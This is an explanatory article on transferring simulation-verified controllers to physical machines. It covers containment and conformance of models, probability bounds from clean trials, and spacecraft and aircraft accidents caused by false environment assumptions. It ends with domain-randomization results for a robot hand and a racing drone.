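# Sim-to-real transfer of controllers trained and verified in formal simulations

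## What a guarantee proven in simulation says about a physical system

Sim-to-real transfer is the practice of developing a controller, a rule that turns measurements into actions, in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers do this in robotics, aviation and medicine. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives the two usual reasons, which are that a learner can try dangerous actions in a simulator without risk, and that simulated experience is often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect than real experience. Because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the machine does, a controller that satisfies its safety rule in simulation can violate it on the machine.

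Sometimes engineers go beyond testing and prove mathematically that the simulated system is safe. The proof is about the model, and it applies to the physical machine only under certain conditions. Engineers can state these conditions exactly but can never check them completely on real hardware.

### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart rolls toward a wall at 2 metres per second and must stop before reaching it. The cart, its brakes and the floor under it make up the plant, the physical system being controlled. A sensor measures the distance to the wall, and the controller (machine-learning researchers say "policy") applies the brakes when that distance falls below a threshold. The controller and plant form a closed loop, because braking changes the distance and the controller responds to the sensor's new reading. The specification states exactly what the loop must do or must never do, which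 in this case is that the cart must never touch the wall.

A simulator is a program that computes how the plant would respond. The simplest one for this cart assumes that the brakes slow it at exactly 1 m/s² from the instant of the command. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so a cart moving at 2 m/s stops in 2 metres. If the controller brakes 2.3 metres from the wall, the cart stops 30 centimetres short of it in every simulated run. On a damp floor, where the brakes slow the physical cart at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 metres to stop and hits the wall.

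A guarantee proven for a simulator's single behaviour may not hold for a physical plant, whose behaviour varies. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports bench tests of a car brake in eight conditions, including wet, corroded, cold and hot, with the same commanded pressure each time. No single parameter setting described the brake. A model fitted jointly to six of the tests had a mean-square error in brake pressure 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to one test each.

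So the model needs a range. Suppose the cart's deceleration may be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s² and the brakes may take up to 0.1 seconds to engage. These ranges form the uncertainty set, which contains the model errors, disturbances and parameter values that a guarantee covers. The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from its starting states under everything the uncertainty set allows. Suppose the controller now brakes 3 metres from the wall. In the worst case, the cart rolls 0.2 metres before the brakes engage and 2.5 metres after; in the best case, it needs 1.67 metres to stop. It comes to rest between 0.3 and 1.33 metres from the wall, so no reachable state touches the wall. A few inequalities are enough to prove the specification because this is a formal model, meaning a description precise enough for proofs.

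An invariant set serves a similar purpose without calculating forward in time. It is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside, as long as the assumptions hold. For the braking cart, one such set contains every state in which the distance to the wall exceeds the speed squared divided by 1.6, which is the stopping distance on the weakest permitted brakes. As the cart brakes, its stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as its distance to the wall, so it stays in the set and does not hit the wall.

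### Three things called "verified in simulation"

A guarantee "proven in simulation" can mean only that the simulator was run many times without a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) describes more targeted methods, which treat the system as a black box and search for disturbances that make it fail. A failure found this way is conclusive evidence that the system can fail, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds none leaves open how much it missed.

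A guarantee can also be a statistical bound. An engineer draws runs at random from a stated distribution of floors and speeds and concludes, with some confidence, that the failure probability under that distribution is below some figure. Or a guarantee can be a proof over all behaviours of the model, as with the cart's reachable set. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use the strict definition in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, under which a system satisfies a safety property only if every trace (the record of one run) satisfies it.

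An oily floor shows how much these results differ. Suppose one floor in a thousand is oily, which cuts the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², so that the cart needs at least 4 metres to stop. A hundred random runs would all miss the oil about 90% of the time. A statistical bound of 1% on failures would be true, but it would allow ten times as many crashes as the oil causes. The proof above does not cover oil, because 0.5 m/s² lies outside its range. Widening the range to include that value makes the proof fail, which at least alerts the engineer to the problem. A proof is the strongest of these results, but it covers only the conditions included in the model.

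### When the proof carries over

B(plant) denotes the set of all behaviours of the physical closed loop, and B(model) denotes the set of all behaviours of the modelled one.

- Every behaviour in B(plant) is also in B(model).
- No behaviour in B(model) breaks the specification.
- Therefore no behaviour in B(plant) breaks the specification.

We can settle the claim about B(model) by logic and computation, but whether B(model) contains every behaviour of the plant is an empirical question about physical things such as brakes and floors. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, treat containment of reachable sets as both sufficient and necessary for transferring safety properties. It is necessary because if the plant can reach even one state that the model cannot, then "never reaches that state" is true of the model and false of the plant. Lützow and Althoff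 also concede that one can check containment on a physical system only against a finite number of measurements, and never prove it in general. Engineers call the testable form of this relation conformance.

Containment requires the model to include every behaviour the physical system can show, but not to predict accurately which one will occur. The cart model can therefore meet this requirement even though it cannot predict where the cart will stop to within a metre.

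This is also why the argument works for "never" and fails for "can". Suppose that the cart must also be able to stop within half a metre of the wall so that a worker can load it. Some of the model's behaviours, those with weak brakes, meet this requirement. But a physical cart whose brakes always deliver exactly 1.1 m/s² is well inside the uncertainty set and always stops at least 0.98 metres away. "Never touches the wall" carries over to this cart because it holds for every behaviour in the model, and the cart's behaviours are a subset of those. "Can stop within half a metre" does not carry over, because it holds for only some of the model's behaviours, and the physical cart has none of them.

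A behaviour is called spurious if the model allows it but the plant cannot produce it. Spurious behaviours can arise simply from recording the reachable states separately for each time step. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, give the example of a resting pendulum that is nudged once, to the left or to the right, and then has the same displaced angle at two successive steps. The reachable set at each step contains both the left and the right position, so the two sets alone also allow the pendulum to jump from left to right, which no real run does.

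A goal can still transfer if the engineer states it as a property of every behaviour of the model. Every run of the cart model ends at rest within 1.5 metres of the wall, no more than 3 seconds after the cart reaches the threshold, so the same is true of any plant that the model contains. A wider uncertainty set makes it easier to believe that the model contains the plant, but it also makes the proof harder to get. Ruchkin and colleagues report the same trade-off with neural-network controllers. They began with simple models that they could verify and widened them step by step.

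Containment can also fail because the model lacks a whole kind of event. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied this with another cart and wall. The cart earns a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, where the wall blocks the way. This is a simple hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion (rolling) with discrete switches (the speed drops to zero on contact). A model without the wall is exact on every run that doesn't touch it, so it passes any test that compares it only with such runs. If a random run touches the wall with probability r, N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. At the farthest wall position r was 0.0024, so a hundred test runs would all miss the wall 79% of the time. A planner that used the model without the wall to choose its actions drove right in every episode and stayed pinned against the wall, missing essentially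 all the available reward.

That result casts doubt on testing a model with random inputs. The cart rarely hit the wall under random actions but inevitably hit it under optimised ones, because the optimiser steered it to exactly where the model's predictions were too favourable.

### The risk that remains

Since nobody can prove containment for a physical machine, the sensible thing is to give its failure a probability. Call the model valid on a given run if it contains what the plant does on that run. Every physical failure happens either while the model is valid or while it is not, so

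P(failure) ≤ P(failure, given a valid model) + P(invalid model).

The inequality does not assume independence. A complete proof sets the term for a valid model to zero, so the bound equals the probability that the model is invalid. If 2% of floors fall outside the cart's uncertainty set, even a flawless proof leaves a bound of 2%. The true risk may be smaller, since some of those floors will have unusually good grip.

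Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove a graded version, in which the guarantee weakens but still holds when the model and plant differ a little. Suppose the simulated cart stays at least 0.3 metres from the wall in 99% of runs, and the physical cart's path stays within 0.2 metres of the simulated one in 98% of runs. Then the physical cart stays at least 0.1 metres from the wall in at least 97% of runs, because the failure probabilities add and the safety margin shrinks by the distance between the paths. The 99% and 98% figures refer to the same distribution of inputs. Where an attacker might choose the inputs, Qin and colleagues require the bound on the distance between the paths to hold for the worst input, which they note is harder to verify.

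Data can bound the probability that a model is invalid. In the brake study, a model with p fitted uncertainty parameters and m test runs contains a new run with an expected probability of at least 1 − p/(m + 1). A model with ten parameters would need 999 runs to reach 99%. Lützow, Urbano and their co-authors say that eight runs are far too few for a useful guarantee, and that the bound applies only to future runs comparable with the recorded ones.

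The guarantee weakens the longer the system runs. *AI Harness* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, considers a system that starts in an invariant set and whose assumptions may fail at each step with some small probability. Adding these probabilities over a finite number of steps gives an upper bound on the chance that the system leaves the set. If each stop of the cart carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad floor, the bound is 1% after 100 stops and 100% after 10,000, at which point it rules nothing out. The paper also points out that a failure mode the designers left out has no known probability to add, so the inequality still holds but the bound can't be calculated.

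### What clean trials can show

The most direct evidence about a failure probability is a run of trials without a failure. If each trial fails independently with probability p, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual convention rejects any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. At 95% confidence, then, n clean trials exclude failure probabilities above

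1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Clean trials | Failure probabilities excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 13.9% |
| 50 | above 5.8% |
| 300 | above 1.0% |
| 3,000,000 | above one in a million |

The failure probability is how often the cart hits the wall, while the confidence describes the evidence for a bound on that probability. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, classical 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time. Saying that the rate is below the bound with 95% probability is a different, Bayesian claim, and it requires a prior distribution of belief about the rate, set before the trials.

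The rule supports weaker claims than intuition does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest that a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without failure probably fails less than once per million miles. By the arithmetic above, a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still complete a million miles without failure 37% of the time, so the confidence in their figure is only 63%. They stress that the inference holds only in the same operating domain and might fail if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

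Trials in a simulator bound the failure probability of the simulated system, but no number of them bounds the difference between the simulator and the physical system. Trials on the physical system need no model, but they require running a controller that may be unsafe. Tangri and Calliess avoid this by recording runs of a controller already in safe service, then reweighting each run by how much more or less likely the new controller would have been to choose the same actions. This gives an upper bound on the new controller's expected cost on the physical system before it runs there. The bound holds however inaccurate the simulator is, though a poor simulator increases the amount of data required. The method needs a safe controller to start from and a new controller that does not differ too much from it. "Safe" here means that the average cost is below a threshold, which is a weaker guarantee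 than never failing.

### The premises

Written out in full, the case for the physical cart depends on a good deal besides the proof:

- The floor, the load and the approach speed stay within the environment assumptions, the conditions on the world that the proof takes as given.
- The uncertainty set is large enough to cover the difference between model and cart.
- The software on the cart computes what the verified controller computes, down to the rounding of numbers.
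- The sensor reading bears a known relation to the true distance. This is much harder to defend when a camera and a neural network replace the range sensor.
- Any physical trials are independent of one another and resemble the conditions of use. Twenty stops on one dry afternoon are closer to a single trial.
- Wear does not carry the brakes out of the uncertainty set after deployment, or a monitor detects the change in time to act.
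- Whoever approves the cart has sound rules for deciding when a simulated run counts as evidence.

Designs for safe AI based on world models, such as the Open Agency Architecture, rely on the same transfer. In the scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The proof protects people only if the model includes every relevant way the real world can respond. This is the same containment premise as for the cart, but the plant is vastly larger.

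## Landers and aircraft that failed when an environment assumption was false

The Schiaparelli Mars lander, the Hakuto-R Moon lander, the first Ariane 5 rocket, an Airbus A320 at Warsaw and the Boeing 737 MAX all passed their engineers' analysis and then crashed in conditions the analysis had left out. The engineers relied on simulations, tests and reviews rather than complete proofs, but a proof based on the same assumptions would not have prevented the crashes.

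### Schiaparelli: a negative altitude above Mars

Schiaparelli was a 577-kilogram test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016 to prepare for a later mission. On 19 October it hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

Before the Mars landing, engineers could check the whole sequence only in an end-to-end simulator, which had sub-models of the atmosphere, parachute, sensors and thrusters. They ran it many times with randomly varied parameters and set their design margins from the results. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry board's findings, calls this approach state of the art but adds that one mistake in any sub-model can ruin everything.

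The software tracked the lander's orientation by adding up the rotation rates measured by its gyroscopes over time. When the rotation rate exceeds a gyroscope's range, the sensor saturates and raises a flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as rotating at exactly the sensor's maximum rate.

The parachute opened at about Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07. The lander then swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second, fast enough to saturate the sensor. The software added up a constant rotation in one direction, even though the lander was swinging both ways. According to *European Mars Lander Crash Caused by 1-Second Glitch*, this lasted about a second and left the computed orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were nearly upside down.

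For almost a minute the error did no harm. The swinging died away, a timer released the heat shield, and the radar altimeter came on and worked correctly. The software then combined the radar's distance with the false orientation:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle between the radar beam and straight down)

With the radar beam pointing almost straight down, a distance of 4 km means an altitude of about 4 km. At 165 degrees the cosine is −0.97, so the same distance gives an altitude of −3.9 km. The software had no rule against negative altitudes. It compared the radar with the inertial estimate, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds, but the engineers had planned only for a disagreement that a faulty radar might cause. Since landing without the radar was impossible, the software went on to use it with the wrong orientation.

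The lander dropped its parachute, fired its thrusters and shut them off after three seconds, the earliest moment the control logic allowed. It was 3.7 km above the ground and fell for 34 seconds. The shut-off rule compared the lander's total energy with a threshold, using a computed altitude of 3.6 km below ground. At that altitude, each kilogram has a potential energy of about −13 kilojoules, and its kinetic energy at 150 metres per second is 11 kilojoules, so the total was negative.

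The assumption about the parachute was in the simulator's model, which left out sideways movement and the pulsing of the canopy's area as it inflates. The board concluded that the pulsing alone could explain the high rates. Varying the parameters could not produce a motion that the equations left out, as with the missing wall in Aguilar Martín's cart model. NASA had seen similar parachute behaviour in wind tunnels and on earlier flights. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the opening with its own model, many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. A pre-flight run by ESA's project had also shown a rate above 150 degrees per second, but nobody did a worst-case analysis around it.

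Engineers believed that the saturation flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but this assumption was barely documented. Nobody recorded the true duration when the project accepted the sensor, and nobody tested saturation after delivery. If the error grew evenly over the second, a 15-millisecond flag would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees.

Simple checks could have caught the error in flight, since altitude can't be negative and an upside-down lander doesn't receive radar echoes from the ground. The board thought a landing might still have been possible, because the radar could have supplied the orientation relative to the vertical. The high-altitude drop test that the project cancelled would have been of limited help, because it was subsonic and the violent parachute forces grow steeply only above about Mach 1.4.

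The flight software met its specification, so a check of the code against that specification would have passed. The software reproduced a sign error in the specified algorithm, but the error did not affect the outcome.

### Hakuto-R: a crater rim below the flight path

The Japanese company ispace tried to land Hakuto-R on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japan time. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface when its software computed an altitude of zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

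The explanation comes from the company's own analysis of its flight data, not from an independent board. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The software kept a running estimate of the altitude and rejected any measurement too far from it. The jump exceeded the limit, so the software classed the altimeter as faulty and stopped using its measurements. Mehta notes in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser rangefinder had measured the drop correctly. The cliff accounts for about 3 km of the 5 km altitude error, and ispace does not break down the rest. The estimate may well have drifted further once it no longer received corrections.

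The lander's software relied on the assumption that the ground under the flight path would never change height fast enough to look like a broken sensor. ispace names no document that stated this assumption, but it was implicit in the filter's limit and in the terrain that the engineers chose to simulate. It became false when ispace moved the landing site to Atlas crater, some time after the critical design review of February 2021. The new site was a more interesting destination, according to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash finds investigation*. The company ran many landing simulations but concedes that they did not adequately include the terrain on the way to the site. The rim of Atlas was already mapped, so a single simulation with the real height profile of the new route would probably have shown the problem.

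Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R both failed after their designers had treated a disagreement between the altimeter and the lander's estimate as a sign of a bad altimeter, but in both cases the altimeter was right. After Schiaparelli, Tolker-Nielsen's board recommended a check on sudden changes in altitude, since a lander cannot, for example, go from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. Hakuto-R had roughly this type of check, and it rejected a correct measurement. The largest possible jump in altitude depends on the terrain, so the check itself relies on an assumption about the environment.

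ispace's chief technology officer told Scientific American that the company had modified the software and chosen the approach to the site more carefully for its second lander, but that lander also crashed (*A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*).

### Ariane 501, Warsaw and the 737 MAX

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traces the loss to navigation software carried over from Ariane 4. One routine converted a quantity related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of such an overflow, but they protected only four to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the other three small. This was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4, but Ariane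 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the conversion overflowed.

The overflow shut down the backup navigation unit and, about 0.05 seconds later, the active one, which ran identical software. The main computer treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The routine that overflowed had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, and the engineers kept it on Ariane 5 so that the two rockets would share software.

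The project partners had agreed to assume that the variable would stay within a certain size, but the source code did not include a justification. They had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial reference unit's specification, so the supplier had no reason to test the unit against it. The inquiry board, chaired by Lions, concluded that feeding simulated Ariane 5 accelerations into a real unit on the ground would have exposed the fault. Engineers did simulate complete flights, but they used software models in place of the two units.

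In the Warsaw accident of 14 September 1993, the false assumption was the Airbus A320's definition of "on the ground". Ground spoilers and reverse thrust are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's logic kept them locked until it had landed. The reversers required both main landing gear legs to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers required either the same compression or wheel speeds above 72 knots on both sides. Lufthansa flight 2904 touched down without meeting either condition, according to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) by Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw.

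The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, so they approached about 20 knots fast, and they banked to counter a crosswind. The right leg touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left leg touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the spoilers and reversers unlocked only then. The crew could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died. At its average deceleration, it needed about 310 metres more to stop. It had travelled 755 metres between the two touchdowns, though braking earlier would not have saved all of that distance.

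The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The commission listed two contributing factors: the braking logic, and an operations manual that allowed crews to add 20 knots for wind shear but didn't explain how to calculate the longer landing distance.

The logic satisfied the specification that reverse thrust must never deploy in the air, since both landing gear legs are compressed only when the aircraft is on the ground. But an aircraft can be on the ground without both legs compressed, so the logic violated the specification that the brakes must be available after touchdown. The manufacturer's analysis after the accident confirmed that the wings carried too much of the weight for both legs to compress until the airspeed fell to 136 knots. Engineers could presumably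 have done that calculation before the accident.

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone aboard. On both flights, an automatic function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down when it should not have. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which air meets the wing. Boeing's hazard assessments explicitly assumed "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions" (Shepardson, 2019), and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed this assumption.

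*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that the pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents did not respond as the safety assessments had assumed. The NTSB's chairman said that the crews had faced multiple alarms and alerts at the same time, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Assumptions like these could be checked by putting ordinary crews in a flight simulator with all the alarms that a bad sensor sets off. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about pilots. Boeing's revised MCAS uses both sensors, and Shepardson reports that it cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The system therefore no longer relies on one sensor, and safety depends less on how pilots react.

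### Bugs around machine-checked proofs

Software offers a closer test of what happens when a system has a real proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers at once and keeps their data consistent, and each came with a machine-checked proof.

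Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, looked for assumptions and guessed how each might fail. They tested their guesses with a tool that disturbs the network and the disk in ways the operating system permits, such as duplicating a message or interrupting a write. When they found a bug in one system, they checked for it in the others. They reported their findings to the developers, who confirmed nearly all of them.

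The researchers found 16 bugs. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, and found none there.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Chapar relied on a network that never duplicates messages; a repeated message could overwrite newer data |
| Specification | 2 | A test condition in Chapar was always true, so it tested nothing |
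| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool passed any program, even a deliberately false one |

In one borderline case among the 11, Verdi crashed when a function generated from its verified code ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover. IronFleet's developers disputed one of the specification bugs. They said they had known that their specification did not guarantee that each request runs exactly once, and that their definition of correctness didn't require it.

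Here the network and the disk correspond to the plant, and the developers' description of them is the formal model. The proofs were effective within that model. In four widely used systems without proofs, a year of bug reports included 12 protocol bugs, though Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly because those systems are far larger and have many more users. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools totaled only a few hundred lines, so testing them is feasible. The toolkit Fonseca and colleagues built to do this detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

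### Four kinds of false assumption

The failed assumptions in the five cases fall into four kinds, and most of the cases involve more than one.

| Kind | False assumptions | What could have exposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Range of conditions | Schiaparelli: the parachute opens gently. Hakuto-R: the ground never drops 3 km at once. Warsaw: both legs compress soon after touchdown | Worst-case runs, other agencies' flight data, terrain maps |
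| Sensor behaviour | Schiaparelli: the flag lasts 15 milliseconds. Both landers: a disagreement means a bad altimeter. 737 MAX: one sensor is enough | Tests beyond the sensor's limits, comparison with independent sensors |
| Human behaviour | 737 MAX: pilots respond at once and correctly. Warsaw: crews respect the tailwind limit | Trials with ordinary crews and realistic alarms |
| Change after verification | Ariane 501: the old velocity limit holds on the new rocket. Hakuto-R: the simulations still cover the route | A fresh analysis whenever the vehicle, route or use changes |

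A formal proof would have helped most with the ranges of input values. To prove that Ariane's conversion could not overflow, engineers would have had to state a maximum for the horizontal variable, and anyone who compared that maximum with the new trajectory would have seen the conflict. Lions's board recommended a similar step, a review to identify every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives.

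A proof helps less with assumptions about sensors, since the engineers on Schiaparelli would have entered their assumption of 15 milliseconds as a fact. Assumptions about human behaviour are harder still, because no physical law limits how long a pilot takes to recognise a fault. Experiments can supply a probability of a late response, but no bound that always holds. After a system changes, the old proof covers only the earlier version. Runtime monitors, which check assumptions while the machine operates, can catch some violations of every kind.

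Several of the harmful mechanisms were safety measures against other failures. Hakuto-R's filter guarded against a broken altimeter, and the A320's lock prevented reverse thrust in flight. Ariane's shutdown rule made sense for a random hardware fault, because a working backup would take over, but it was useless against a design error that both units shared.

### What accident reports leave out

Inquiries follow crashes, so there are no inquiry reports on systems whose assumptions held, or on systems whose assumptions were false but did no damage. Tolker-Nielsen's board remarked that Schiaparelli would probably have landed successfully if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and that nobody would then have discovered the other root causes. Engineers could have cited the landing as evidence for a parachute model that was still wrong.

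Crash reports alone can't show how dangerous a false assumption is, because they leave out the flights that had false assumptions but didn't crash. Suppose that five landers crash because of a false assumption. The chance of a crash given a false assumption would be 50% if ten landers had flown with one, but 2.5% if two hundred had, and the five reports would look the same in both cases. Accidents chosen because an assumption failed also can't show that assumptions fail more often than welds or valves do.

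Hindsight also makes the missed check look easier than it was. Lions noted that reviews in a programme the size of Ariane 5 successfully handle thousands of problems, but an accident report describes only the one that got through. Accident reports also omit the cases where a safety measure worked. A filter like Hakuto-R's may have saved other spacecraft from faulty altimeters without prompting an inquiry.

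The study by Fonseca and colleagues is less exposed to this bias because they picked three verified systems and then looked for bugs, instead of starting from failures. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers searched mainly source code and specifications. They acknowledge that their study may under-represent bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system, and that they cannot tell how many they missed.

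## A robot hand and a racing drone trained by varying the simulator

Schiaparelli's engineers varied a simulator's parameters to set their design margins. Robotics researchers vary them to train the controller, a method called domain randomization. Policies trained this way have worked on physical machines without any training on them. Whether an engineer can guarantee in advance that a policy will transfer depends on how the machine compares with the simulators used in training.

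### One policy for many simulators

For the cart from the first section, the method would work like this:

1. The engineer picks parameters that the simulator may have wrong, such as the cart's mass, the floor's friction, the brake delay and the lighting in a camera image, and gives each one a range.
2. At the start of each simulated run, or episode, the program draws a new value for every parameter.
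3. The policy controls the cart for that episode and earns a reward, for example for stopping near the wall without touching it.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, adjusts the policy to raise its average reward over all the draws.

The policy never receives the drawn values. If it reacts only to the current distance and speed, it has to brake at a point that suits the whole range, because weak and strong brakes look the same until the cart uses them. A policy with memory can compare readings. A fall in speed from 2.00 to 1.92 m/s in the first tenth of a second of braking means a deceleration of 0.8 m/s², while a fall to 1.95 m/s means 0.5 m/s². A short brake test far from the wall is therefore enough to work out where the real stop must begin.

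Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that the best policy for a hidden, randomly drawn simulator generally depends on the history of the run. Training for the highest average reward therefore favours policies that identify the plant as they act, without anyone having to program them to do so. Engineers often use recurrent neural networks for such policies because these networks carry an internal state from one step to the next.

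### From finding objects to turning a cube

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues varied only what a camera sees. They wanted a neural network to locate an object on a table from one webcam image. For each training image, they randomized the object positions, lights, camera angles and textures, and added as many as ten distracting objects. They deliberately made the textures unrealistic, using plain colours, gradients and checks. They hypothesized that with enough variety in training, the real world would look to the network like one more variation.

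The network trained on no real images of the objects, yet it located eight geometric shapes in real images to within about 1.5 cm on average. Its error in simulation was smaller, at 0.3 to 0.5 cm. A robot that used two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when the training images used fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving distracting objects out of the training images raised the average error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

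In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to contact and motion. A standard program worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and a five-fingered robot hand had to turn them without dropping the cube. The researchers could not accurately model the cube's friction and looseness, so they relied on varying the simulator.

In an earlier project the team had spent months tuning the simulator parameter ranges by hand, but this time an algorithm set them. Training began in a single simulator calibrated to the physical hand. The algorithm repeatedly set one parameter to an edge of its current range, drew the others at random and measured the policy's performance. It widened the range at that edge if the average over enough trials was above an upper threshold, and narrowed it if the average was below a lower threshold. By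 the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s². The cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Akkaya and colleagues first compared policies on an easier task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 in a row.

| Ranges used in training | Mean successes in simulation (500 trials) | Mean successes on the hand (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
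| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the physical hand one achieved five times as many successes as the other. The simulated test drew its parameters from the hand-chosen ranges, so it couldn't show that those ranges no longer suited the hardware. The team also reran a policy that had averaged 18.8 successes in the earlier project, and this time it averaged 4.0, presumably because both the hand and the simulation had changed.

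For the Rubik's cube, each policy had ten trials with the same scramble, which took 43 successful moves. The hand started from a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The best policy completed at least half the moves in 60% of trials and all of them in 20%. The policy with manually chosen ranges never got halfway. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors for the angles of its faces. When the hand relied on cameras alone, the best policy got halfway in 20% of trials and never finished. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the best policy's 20% rate of full success runs from about 3% to 56%.

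The team also tested whether the policy identified the plant as it acted. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased the network's internal state mid-run, the time per flip jumped and then fell again. They also trained a second, small network to predict from that internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of a run, but within seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. Predictions of the cube's mass reached only 50 to 60% accuracy, perhaps because mass matters less for turning the faces.

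### A drone trained on its own measured errors

A racing drone flies near its physical limits, and a policy that has to work for many possible drones would presumably fly more slowly. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) measured the simulator's errors instead. They first trained their system, Swift, in an uncorrected simulator, then flew it around the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its true position.

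The recordings showed two kinds of error. The drone's estimate of its own position and speed drifted differently on each flight, so the researchers fitted a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the drift and drew a new, plausible pattern from it for each simulated flight. The errors in predicted acceleration were largely repeatable, so they corrected each prediction by the average error in the five most similar recorded moments. They then continued training in the corrected simulator. They varied the perception errors but state that they did not randomize the drone's dynamics.

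Swift raced three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates, using only its onboard sensors and computer. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest race time by half a second. It lost 10 of the 25 races, four after hitting the opponent, four after hitting a gate and two because it was slower.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift, in simulation, with a policy trained by ordinary domain randomization. Both finished the course under ideal conditions, but with realistic aerodynamics or realistic perception errors, only Swift could complete a lap. The researchers concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, since only Swift had real flight data. When they gave the other policy the same model of perception errors, it got further round the track, but still only Swift finished reliably. However,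 Swift's perception system assumes that the track looks as it did during training, and a change in lighting can make it fail.

### Simulation-trained robots in 2025 and 2026

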